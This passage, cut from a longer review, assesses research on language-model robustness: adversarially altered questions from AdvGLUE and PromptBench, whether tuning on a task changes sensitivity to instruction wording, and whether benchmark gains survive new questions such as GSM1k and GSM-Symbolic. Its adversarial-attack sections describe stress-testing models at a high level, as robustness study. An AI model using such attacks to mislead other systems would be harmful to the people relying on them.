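| Best leaderboard model | 92.7% | 65.8% | 26.9 |
| GPT-4 | 88.3% | 78.4% | 9.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 67.4% | 11.8 |

The leaderboard model, which was presumably trained on GLUE like most entries, was the most accurate on the original questions and the least accurate on the altered ones. This fits the idea that heavy training on a task makes a model fragile, but also the simpler explanation that AdvGLUE contains questions chosen to make models of this type fail.

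A further experiment supports the simpler explanation. The researchers made new alterations to questions from the same five datasets, this time to fool the chat models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. Compared with the original questions, GPT-4's accuracy was 32.0 points lower on those aimed at Alpaca, 28.6 points lower on those aimed at Vicuna, and 24.3 points lower on those aimed at StableVicuna. It had lost only about 10 points on AdvGLUE. The two tests used attacks aimed at different models, while GPT-4's exposure to GLUE stayed the same.

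The size of the increase is uncertain. Unless people checked the new questions as strictly as AdvGLUE's, some of the alterations will have changed the right answer. GPT-4 scored only 23% on the QQP question pairs aimed at Alpaca, far below chance, which could mean that the attack changed whether the two questions in many pairs had the same meaning.

The choice of surrogate doesn't rule out a familiarity effect either. The BERT and RoBERTa surrogates may have been easy to fool partly because they had learned patterns from GLUE's training data that don't hold elsewhere, and other models trained on GLUE might have learned the same patterns. To test this, researchers could design one set of attacks against a BERT model trained on SST-2 and another against a BERT model trained on restaurant reviews. If the first set fooled Flan-T5 much more often, shared training data would be a likely reason.

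Answers outside the permitted options also affect these results. When the instruction warned GPT-3.5 that the text might be adversarial, the share of such answers rose from 2.6% on the original questions to 9.8% on the altered ones. This increase could account for up to half of its 14.4-point fall in accuracy with this instruction. GPT-4 rarely gave such answers, but when it did, it often called a sentence "neutral".

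### Robustness across model versions

Robustness can change sharply from one version of a model to the next, which suggests that familiarity is not the main influence on it. Developers have little reason to remove old datasets from the training data, so if familiarity were the main influence, successive versions should behave fairly similarly on those datasets. In *Robustness Over Time*, later extended to newer models, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) combined altered instructions from PromptBench with questions from GLUE and AdvGLUE, gave them to successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen, and found no steady improvement.

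The largest change Liu and colleagues describe for GPT-3.5 was in the November 2023 version. On ordinary film-review sentences with unaltered instructions, it scored 18.9%, compared with 87.4% for the version before it and 74.2% for the version after. With altered instructions, it scored 3.8%, compared with 55.6% and 43.0%. Its PDR of about 80% was roughly double that of the other versions, but it lost only 15 points of accuracy, while they each lost more than 30. Liu and colleagues found that its answers often ignored the required format. A change in how the model answered is a better explanation than OpenAI removing sentiment analysis from its training and then putting it back, which is hard to believe.

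Low clean accuracy also distorted the PDR of the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3. On QNLI, it had the lowest accuracy of its family in most tests, but also the best PDR. The researchers attribute its low accuracy to the answer labels. Llama models split "not_entailment" into five tokens, and their answers often had the right meaning but not the exact label.

Among the stronger models, the changes were smaller and not always improvements. On QNLI with altered instructions, three successive versions of GPT-4o from 2024 scored 88.9%, 88.1% and 83.0%. OpenAI doesn't publish its tuning data, so we can't tell from these results whether tuning on QNLI contributed to the decline. These models are now well out of date, but the decline is still a reason not to assume that a difference between two models comes from their training tasks.

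### A better pair of models

The comparisons so far involve either models that differ in many ways or a single model whose tuning data covered all the tasks. T0++, which reportedly had no natural language inference in its tuning data, could help with both problems. Like Flan-T5, it reportedly descends from a T5 with extra training at continuing text, and it has an 11-billion-parameter version. Neither *PromptRobust* nor the ChatGPT study tested T0++.

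Researchers could attack Flan-T5 and T0++ on sentiment and paraphrase datasets, which are familiar to both models, and on inference datasets, which are familiar only to Flan-T5. Suppose Flan-T5 were 5 points harder to attack than T0++ on the first group but 5 points easier to attack on the second. This 10-point shift would be evidence that familiarity weakens robustness, while the opposite pattern would suggest that it helps.

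The attacks would have to target each model directly, since attacks developed against a surrogate model favour whichever model least resembles it. The researchers should also score each model by which permitted answer it assigns the highest probability, so that an answer in the wrong form doesn't count as a successful attack, and include only questions that both models answer correctly before the attack. The two tuning collections differ in other ways, such as the number of tasks and the wording of the instructions, so the result would still be less conclusive than that of the two-copy experiment.

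## Does training on a task make a model more sensitive to how the instruction is worded?

Training on a task usually makes a model less sensitive to how the instruction is worded, particularly if the model is small or did the task badly before training. It may also leave the model slightly better with the wording used in training than with others. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence, measuring the same models before and after training on one task. Most other studies compare different wordings, tasks or models, which makes the effect of task training harder to isolate.

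An instruction can be unfamiliar to a model in its wording or in the task it describes. A model tuned on film reviews with the question "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" has been trained on the task, but perhaps not on the wording "Did the critic like this film?", so a low score on that second question suggests a problem with the wording. The same model might have been trained to sort news stories with the instruction "Pick one category for the following text", but not to sort customer complaints. A low score on complaints with that instruction suggests a problem with the task.

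### New wordings

To test wording, Sun and colleagues asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions. For each task, 12 students wrote the instruction they would use themselves, which produced 319 in total. The researchers compared these with instructions from each model's own tuning data, using questions from MMLU and from 14 tasks in BIG-Bench Lite, a small subset of BIG-Bench. They counted the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's answer, so answers in the wrong form could not lower a score.

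The table gives average accuracy over four groups of tasks, with the standard deviation between wordings in brackets.

| Model | Familiar wordings | New wordings | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 57.3% (1.7) | 54.2% (5.1) | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 61.4% (2.1) | 59.2% (5.2) | 2.2 |
| T0++ | 52.6% (2.3) | 49.8% (2.8) | 2.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.1% (2.3) | 38.5% (4.7) | 5.6 |
| Alpaca-13B | 49.1% (2.3) | 43.9% (4.9) | 5.2 |

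The paper's introduction gives a much larger average drop for Flan-T5-11B, 6.9 points, and its discussion puts the average over all models at more than five. The detailed results support neither figure. They show a drop of 2.2 points for Flan-T5-11B and an average of 3.8. (The paper also prints a deviation of 14.0 for Alpaca-13B with new wordings, but the four figures behind it average 4.9.)

A few tasks account for much of the decline. With new wordings, Alpaca-7B fell from 51.4% to 18.1% on VitaminC, a fact-checking task, but did slightly better on the other task in that group. T0++ fell from 99.6% to 60.9% on WinoWhy, a task that involves judging whether an explanation is sound, and this accounts for most of its overall drop. A near-perfect score that depends on the wording suggests that T0++ had learned a shortcut for the task rather than how to judge explanations.

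On MMLU, new wordings made almost no difference to Flan-T5 or T0++. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the students' MMLU instructions happened to resemble the familiar ones. In Flan-T5-11B, the representations of new wordings were closer to those of familiar wordings on MMLU than on BIG-Bench. But across individual instructions, this distance only weakly predicted the loss of accuracy (p = 0.08). Between 80 million and 11 billion parameters, larger models were no more robust to new wordings.

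The students' instructions might also be worse than the published ones. Sun and colleagues can't rule this out because they gave each model familiar wordings only from its own collection. A simple check would be to give Alpaca the wordings from T0++'s tuning data, and T0++ the wordings from Alpaca's. If each model did best with its own wordings, familiarity would be the likely reason.

### Words that call for a format

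Sun and colleagues also tested Flan-T5-11B with familiar instructions for the wrong task that asked for the same form of answer, such as a choice from a list. Over seven BIG-Bench tasks, the model averaged 57.4% with these and 56.8% with new instructions that students had written for the right task. That difference is too small to mean much, and the model did better with the wrong instructions on only four of the seven tasks. It is more surprising that the wrong instructions worked about as well. The instructions did affect the model, since it scored only 30.0% when told not to do the task. They may have helped mainly by indicating what form of answer to give.

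Experiments by Kung and Peng support this. They tuned copies of a 770-million-parameter T5 on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. Some copies got each task's full definition. The others got only the list of permitted answers for classification tasks, and no definition for other tasks. Both versions did almost equally well on new tasks.

Much of the improvement on classification came from answering in the right format. With one training example per task, the share of answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 12.8% to about 43%, hardly better than picking permitted labels at random. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model had by then learned more than the format. Restricting T0's output to permitted labels raised its accuracy on these tasks from 34.0% to 51.3%, which shows how much format errors can lower measured accuracy.

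A model that relies mainly on the list of answers may look robust to rewording because the rest of the instruction has little effect on it. Words that it associates with another format should disrupt it more easily. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superfluous Instruction* on three models tuned on Flan data. They added the redundant phrase "without generating unrelated text" to the instruction "Answer the following question", then replaced "unrelated" with synonyms and "text" with various nouns.

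Eight of the nouns, such as "articles" and "hypotheses", were characteristic of particular tasks in the Flan templates. The researchers identified them with a score that is high for words common in one task's templates but rare in others'. As a control, they used seven nouns with low scores, such as "opinions". The table gives accuracy on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), neither of which is in the Flan tuning data.

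| Model | Test | No added phrase | Phrase with control nouns | Phrase with task-specific nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | MMLU | 47.1% | 46.9% | 46.3% |
| | BBH | 33.7% | 28.6% | 27.3% |
| Flan-T5-11B | MMLU | 52.5% | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| | BBH | 41.0% | 34.1% | 30.7% |
| Flan-UL2 | MMLU | 53.1% | 48.8% | 37.1% |
| | BBH | 34.5% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Task-specific nouns consistently lowered scores the most, but for the two Flan-T5 models, adding any phrase at all caused most of the loss. Only Flan-UL2 did clearly worse with task-specific nouns than with the control nouns, and its losses varied widely by noun. On MMLU, "answers" lowered its score by 1.2 points, while "questions" lowered it by 35.1 points, to 18.0%.

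That is below the 25% expected from guessing. Suzuki and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct, so many of the answers were probably in the wrong form. Their result contrasts with *PromptRobust*, where Flan-UL2 lost only 5% of its MMLU score when given adversarial instructions. A model can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which words change and how the answers are scored.

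In one BBH task, the model must judge whether a statement about sport is plausible and answer "yes" or "no". Flan-T5-11B often answered "(II)" instead. The Flan templates use "plausible" for a different task with numbered options, and the model had apparently learned to associate the word with that format. It had not trained on the BBH task, so the association must have come from elsewhere in its tuning data. Adding the superfluous phrase led to more "yes" and "no" answers and raised the score.

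### The same sentences as two tasks

Comparing a seen task with an unseen one usually means comparing different texts as well. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (Ni, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using the same sentences for question answering and relation extraction. For a sentence that mentions an architect and a professional institute, the question-answering version has the model choose between statements such as "the architect is an employee of the institute". The relation-extraction version gives the model the two names and has it pick a label such as "per:employee_of". The paper treats question answering as a seen task for all six models and relation extraction as unseen.

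The experiment used 1,000 sentences from each of four datasets, with four wordings of each task. Results are F1 scores, a measure that penalizes both missed and false relations. On the RETACRED dataset, Flan-T5-11B scored 66.8 on the task it had seen in training, with a standard deviation of 1.3 across wordings, and 49.8 on the unseen task, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

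| Model | Seen task: score | Seen task: deviation | Unseen task: score | Unseen task: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | 51.5 | 1.5 | 48.5 | 2.1 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 51.6 | 0.8 | 41.6 | 3.1 |
| T0++ | 28.8 | 0.4 | 25.5 | 1.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | 23.8 | 2.4 | 15.9 | 1.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 26.5 | 2.0 | 19.8 | 2.2 |
| WizardLM-13B | 26.9 | 2.8 | 19.8 | 1.4 |

Flan-T5 and T0++ varied less across instructions on question answering, which they had seen in training, than on relation extraction, which they had not. This is consistent with training on a task making a model less sensitive to wording, but the two tasks also differ in answer format. Choosing between plain statements may be easier, however the instruction is worded, than choosing between labels like "per:employee_of". The four relation-extraction instructions might also differ more from each other than the four question-answering instructions.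 If so, every model would vary more on relation extraction, and agreement between models would add little evidence that training on the task made the difference.

The chat models provide a rough check on this because they had little training on either kind of task. Their scores varied less on relation extraction in eight of 12 comparisons, so its wordings don't seem to be inherently more disruptive, which is some evidence for a familiarity effect. However, Ni and colleagues set these models aside because they scored poorly, and a model with a very low score has less room to vary.

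Four wordings are also too few to measure variation well. Even the difference between deviations of 3.8 and 1.3 is not statistically significant on its own. Some of the figures are doubtful. On the seen task, the Small, Base and Large versions of Flan-T5 all have a deviation of exactly 1.21 on one dataset and 1.63 on another, which looks like a copying error. For Alpaca on the SemEval dataset, the paper gives an average of 0.6 and a deviation of 2.2, which is too large for four scores that have that average and can't be negative.

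The effect on accuracy is less consistent than the paper suggests. Flan-T5-3B scored 4.1 points higher on the unseen task for one dataset and 3.2 points higher for another. Familiarity with a task may make a model less sensitive to wording, but these experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of the format.

### Training with several wordings

Testing a model on the same tasks before and after training on them avoids comparing one task with another. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) further tuned Alpaca on 25 datasets from the FLAN collection, then tested it on ten sets of questions from GLUE. The tasks were familiar by then, but all the test instructions were new. Some were plain, and others were paraphrased or contained typing errors, swapped words or random strings.

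The extra training made film-review classification on SST-2 much less sensitive to the wording of the instruction. On instructions with swapped words, it raised accuracy from 46.4% to 84.2% and reduced the standard deviation between instructions from 25.8 points to 12.6. On instructions with typing errors, it reduced the standard deviation from 15.6 points to 2.0. Part of this improvement may again come from learning to answer with a permitted label.

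The result was the opposite on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. With a random string after the instruction, training raised the deviation from 1.8 to 15.2 points and lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 58.6%. Alpaca may have varied little on CoLA before training because it called nearly every sentence grammatical. Most of the sentences are, so a model that did this would score close to 64.8%.

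Yan and colleagues' main aim was to reduce the variation that remained. Their method, CoIN, adds a second training goal. For each example, the model's internal representation $h$ should be close to $h^+$, its representation of the same example under a different instruction, and far from $h_j^-$, its representations of other examples with the same instruction but different answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

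Here sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and dissimilar pairs. The table compares CoIN with ordinary tuning on the same data. Results are averaged over all instruction types, with deviations between instructions in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary tuning | CoIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.0% (4.1) | 90.4% (3.1) |
| Inference | 64.4% (3.7) | 66.1% (3.5) |
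| Paraphrase | 63.0% (11.0) | 68.5% (5.9) |
| Grammar | 62.0% (9.2) | 68.4% (3.9) |

After ordinary tuning, the model was still very sensitive to how the instruction was worded on the paraphrase and grammar tasks, although it had trained on both. Training on a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will handle a new instruction for it.

Sun and colleagues' remedy works on a similar principle. They froze the model and trained only a short sequence of extra vectors placed before the input. The training penalized differences between the model's predictions under an original instruction and under paraphrases written by GPT-4. On BIG-Bench Lite, accuracy with new wordings rose from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca-7B and from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5-3B, while accuracy with familiar wordings hardly changed. Without the penalty, the extra vectors made almost no difference. Retraining all of Flan-T5-3B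 on the paraphrases, also without the penalty, lowered its accuracy with new wordings to 42.3%, so training on more wordings can evidently make a model less accurate.

### Before and after training on one instruction

Choi's study is closer to ordinary practice, where a developer trains a model on one task with one fixed instruction. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 10,000 query-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a public search dataset, and repeated each training run three times. The experiment had four steps:

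1. Test the model with ten paraphrased instructions, none of them identical to the training instruction.
2. Train it with a single instruction, either a short one or one with a detailed definition of relevance.
3. Test it again with the same ten paraphrases.
4. Compare its instruction sensitivity before and after.

Choi ranked passages by how much more probable the model found the label "Relevant" than "Irrelevant", so it never had to write an answer. The score, nDCG@10, measures how well the top ten results put the relevant passages first. If $M_k$ is the score with paraphrase $k$, $\bar{M}$ is the average, and $K$ is the number of paraphrases (here ten), instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation

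$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(M_k - \bar{M})^2}$$

All figures in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Training instruction | Average score | Sensitivity | Change in sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 37.45 | 9.05 | – |
| | Short | 52.44 | 2.65 | −6.40 (−8.46 to −4.18) |
| | Detailed | 50.15 | 2.99 | −6.07 (−7.81 to −4.07) |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 63.83 | 3.32 | – |
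| | Short | 72.40 | 1.43 | −1.89 (−3.39 to −0.72) |
| | Detailed | 70.96 | 1.52 | −1.80 (−3.22 to −0.51) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 70.96 | 1.26 | – |
| | Short | 74.05 | 0.86 | −0.39 (−1.51 to +0.32) |
| | Detailed | 72.93 | 1.89 | +0.63 (−0.73 to +1.66) |

For the two smaller models, training cut sensitivity by 54% to 71%, mostly by raising scores on the wordings that had worked worst. With the short training instruction, the 1.7B model's score rose from 20.0 to 48.0 on its worst paraphrase, but only from 47.5 to 54.2 on its best.

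Better performance on the task may explain some of the reduced sensitivity to wording, but not all of it. After training, the 1.7B model was less sensitive than the untrained 4B model, even though it was still worse at the task.

At 8B, there was little sensitivity left to remove, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two training instructions is more reliable. Sensitivity was 1.03 points higher after training with the detailed instruction than with the short one (95% interval 0.21 to 1.73), and it was higher in all three runs. A third, fairly detailed instruction gave almost the same result.

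The gap came mainly from three of the ten paraphrases. One asks only "Does the passage answer the query?" and names the two labels. Training with the short instruction raised the 8B model's score on it from 70.2 to 72.7, but training with the detailed instruction lowered it to 69.0. Perhaps the model had come to depend on having relevance defined for it, but the drop is weak evidence because it is smaller than the variation between training runs.

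Results from other models of similar size did not clearly confirm this finding. Gemma-2-9B was also less sensitive after training with the short instruction than with the detailed one, but the difference could be due to chance. Mistral-7B showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. Choi concludes that size alone doesn't determine the effect.

Choi's models were all instruction-tuned before the experiments began, and may already have been trained on MS MARCO or similar tasks. The results therefore show the effect of more training on a task, which may differ from the effect of training on it for the first time. Choi also didn't train a comparison model on an unrelated task with two labels, so some of the steadiness might come from training on any two-label task.

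### An advantage for the trained wording

In a second experiment, Choi trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether products matched a shopper's search, again with one of two instructions. This time both training instructions were also among the ten used for testing.

The effect of training on sensitivity depended on the scoring method. When the model wrote out its answer, sensitivity rose from 1.21 points to 1.41 or 1.71, depending on the training instruction. When Choi took the more probable label instead, sensitivity fell from 1.36 to 1.19 or barely changed, at 1.38. Invalid answers can't explain this difference, because 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels. Differences of a few tenths of a point between studies with different scoring methods therefore mean little.

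We can also check the scores for individual wordings for a link to the wording used in training. The table gives accuracy when we take the more probable label as the model's answer.

| Test instruction | Before training | Trained with instruction 1 | Trained with instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | 64.5% | 69.6% | 68.6% |
| Instruction 10 | 67.0% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Average of all ten | 65.5% | 67.4% | 67.2% |

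Each instruction worked best for the model trained with it, by about one point, or by 1.3 to 1.5 points when the model wrote out its answers. These gaps are small, and Choi doesn't test whether they exceed chance. Most of the improvement on each instruction occurred even when the model had trained with the other instruction, so what it learned about the task largely carried over to new wording.

Training on a task can therefore make a model's performance more consistent but also more dependent on a particular wording. The gain in consistency is the larger effect when the model starts out erratic, as the smaller Qwen3 models and Alpaca did. Dependence on wording is easier to see in a model that already does the task well, because training then has little variation left to remove. In Choi's results, this dependence makes a difference of about one point. Flan-UL2's much larger failures came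 from particular words on tasks outside its tuning data, so they are not evidence that training on a task makes a model fragile on that task.

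## Do gains from familiar tasks survive when the test questions change?

Gains from familiar training material usually survive in part. In one test built on competition maths, five models did much better on problems from a public training set than on similar problems outside it. They kept about 40% of this advantage when small details of the problems changed, and about 15% when the problems needed a new method. Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning gives less direct evidence, and the largest recent comparison of this kind is hard to interpret.

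### Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base (pretrained) models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. The tests included GSM8K, the grade-school word problems described earlier, which most developers know well. They also included MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations that the researchers chose because it differs from ordinary maths benchmarks.

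Each model had 20 attempts at every question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. The table shows the instruction-tuned model's score minus the base model's, in percentage points. In the columns without worked examples, the models still had to reason step by step.

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MedCalc, no examples | MedCalc, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
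| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.7 | +2.6 | −12.3 | +5.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | −14.5 | −3.2 | −22.6 | −1.1 |
| Llama3-3B | +5.2 | +7.4 | −33.1 | −11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | −29.7 | +3.1 | +4.8 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | −30.7 | +1.2 | −9.9 | −2.9 |
| Llama3-70B | −32.7 | −3.9 | −6.8 | −19.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −26.7 | −1.3 | +2.8 | −4.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | −31.2 | −2.1 | −6.1 | −14.6 |
| Average | −20.3 | +0.5 | −10.4 | −6.7 |

Without examples, the base model outscored its instruction-tuned version on MedCalc in six of the eight pairs. Munjal and colleagues conclude that gains from instruction tuning are brittle under distribution shift, but these results don't show a gain that disappears when the questions change. The base models led by even more on GSM8K, the familiar test, and for all five of the larger models, instruction tuning looked less harmful on MedCalc than on GSM8K.

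Prompt format is a more likely cause of the large gaps on GSM8K. Instruction-tuned models had to give their reasoning and answer in a strict data format (JSON), while base models could answer freely and a small helper model picked out the answer. The instruction-tuned Kimi-K2 solved 67.6% of the problems without examples and 95.8% with eight. As in *PromptRobust*, the examples probably helped mainly by showing the model how to present its answer. On MedCalc, asking the instruction-tuned Kimi-K2 to reason step by step raised its score from 38.0% to 70.1%.

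The 20 attempts also differed between base and instruction-tuned models. For base models, the researchers varied the attempts by starting each with a different first token. They sampled from the instruction-tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of solving a problem on each try. Its chance of at least one right answer is $1 - 0.85^{20}$, or 96%, if the 20 tries are independent, but still 15% if they are all copies of one try.

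This could explain an odd result on MedCalc. The smallest base model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 93.3% of the diagnosis questions but only 5.0% of those that ask for a date. Its instruction-tuned version solved 60.0% and 28.3%, respectively. Many diagnostic scores are presumably small whole numbers, which a model can get right by luck in 20 varied guesses, but a date is much harder to guess.

The results with examples fit the researchers' conclusion better, because instruction-tuned models caught up on GSM8K but stayed behind on MedCalc. Varied attempts could also explain this pattern. Nearly every model scored close to the maximum on GSM8K, so extra guesses could add little there, but they could add more on MedCalc. Munjal and colleagues leave using the same sampling method for both kinds of model to future work.

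Some of the scores are also doubtful. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of MedCalc's seven categories. In every category, the base Qwen3-8B's results without examples match the base Qwen3-0.6B's results with one example. The study shows how much the test conditions affect a comparison between base and instruction-tuned models, but it's weak evidence about familiarity.

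### New questions in an old style

Another approach keeps the model and prompt the same and replaces the questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. In a typical GSM8K problem, James sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year. In a typical GSM1k problem, Lee has bought six shares at $40 each, and the solver must work out at what price he must sell them to make $24.

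Any loss of accuracy on GSM1k could mean that the new problems are harder, so the researchers checked this in several ways:

- They matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers.
- They showed people five problems, one of them from GSM1k, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set. On average, these people solved 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 from GSM1k.
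- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference between the sets.

The last check is weak because models that old solve so few word problems that a difference would be hard to see. The human results are more convincing and suggest that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k at almost every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models did too, to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Even the models that dropped most could solve many new problems. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as Llama2-70B, which is over 25 times its size.

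Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons the leading models' scores held up. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that having GSM8K in their training data made no difference. The researchers favour the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination.

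### Where the overlap could lie

A drop on GSM1k doesn't show when in training a model became familiar with GSM8K. To look for memorized test questions, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop more on GSM1k, but the relationship was modest (a rank correlation of 0.36).

Of all the models, Mixtral-8x22b assigned the test set the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their scores dropped by about the same amount on GSM1k. Instruction tuning evidently made the model much more familiar with this kind of text without widening the gap, so the cause of the gap was probably already present after pretraining, though this is only one pair of models.

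Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the test questions an especially high probability. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and used a second model to judge the individual steps. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems, even if the problems never appeared in the data. Developers can also create overlap by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

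Overlap does not always lead to a drop on new questions. Llemma, a maths model, showed almost none, although its developers found a few GSM8K problems in its training data.

These possibilities also complicate the comparison by Munjal and colleagues. A recent base model's pretraining may have included many maths problems, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for models released after November 2023. In that case, instruction tuning adds to existing familiarity, and the base model isn't a control without prior exposure to such problems.

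### New names and numbers

Writing a benchmark from scratch takes a lot of work, and the new questions never match the old ones exactly. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and filled each with 50 different combinations of names and numbers, which gave 50 new versions of the 100-question test. The steps needed to solve each question stayed the same.

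They also made two kinds of larger change. In the first, they added one or two clauses that affect the answer, such as a further price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills in a question about the price of a phone call. In the second, they added a clause meant to be irrelevant, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 25 models.

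| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

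With new names and numbers, some smaller models lost 8 to 12 points, while Llama3-8B-instruct, GPT-4o and o1-mini lost almost nothing. Changing only the names did less damage than changing the numbers. (The largest drop in the full results, from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, may be a copying error, since the instruction-tuned Gemma-7b has exactly the same altered score.)

The extra relevant clauses make the problems longer and harder, so the losses in that column are weak evidence about familiarity. For example, Llama3-8B-instruct's score did not drop when the numbers changed, but it fell by 46 points when the questions became more complicated.

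Even the smaller drops are disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated a model's score on the 100 original questions as exact and tested whether the average over the 50 new sets differed from it. That average is very precise, so a modest difference easily counts as significant. But the original score comes from only 100 questions and could be a few points too high by luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be significant under the test preferred in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post that uses a recent paper as a case study in better statistics. They still defend their own assumptions.

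Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than their average on the new sets. This agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 25 models took the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers, every model would benefit.

This seems to be part of what happened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows each question its own level of difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and the researchers measured this by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

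$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

A question containing 3 and 40 has a $\gamma$ of about 2.1, and one containing 30 and 400 has a $\gamma$ of about 4.1. After Długosz and colleagues accounted for $\gamma$, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Five of the eight also disappeared whenever the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from the training data.

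A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original questions, a true loss of two or three points would often go undetected. The retest lowers the estimated drop in scores from new numbers, but it doesn't show that the drop is zero. It also covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent.

### The irrelevant clauses with newer models

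The most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic* was that adding irrelevant clauses to the questions reduced accuracy, even for the strongest models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes a March 2026 repeat of this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in which accuracy again fell sharply. The repeat used clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6 because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions.

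A different model, GPT-5.5, then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117 of 945. In one rejected clause, an item had been on sale for €12 last month, so the question had two possible prices. On the accepted questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

Much of the original drop may therefore have come from ambiguous questions. Someone who mentions five small kiwis might want them left out of the count. With 117 questions, a drop of a few points could still go undetected, and the filter may have removed the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones. The result was the same with a second judge, Claude Opus, which kept 36% of the clauses, and this is somewhat reassuring. GPT-4o is the most useful of the three models here because it was also in the original study, so its improvement after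 filtering can't come from newer training.

### New problems that defeat the old method

Changing only the numbers in a problem doesn't test whether a model knows when to use a method it has learned. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of American competition problems, in two ways. A *simple* change leaves the original method usable, while a *hard* change alters few words but makes that method fail. The next table paraphrases one original problem and its hard version.

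| | Original | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Ten people sit at a round table. A host picks three at random to give a talk. What is the chance that the three sit in a row? | The host also picks the order of the three speakers. What is the chance that the second speaker sits next to both the first and the third? |
| Method | 10 of the 120 possible groups sit in a row | 20 of the 720 possible orders fit |
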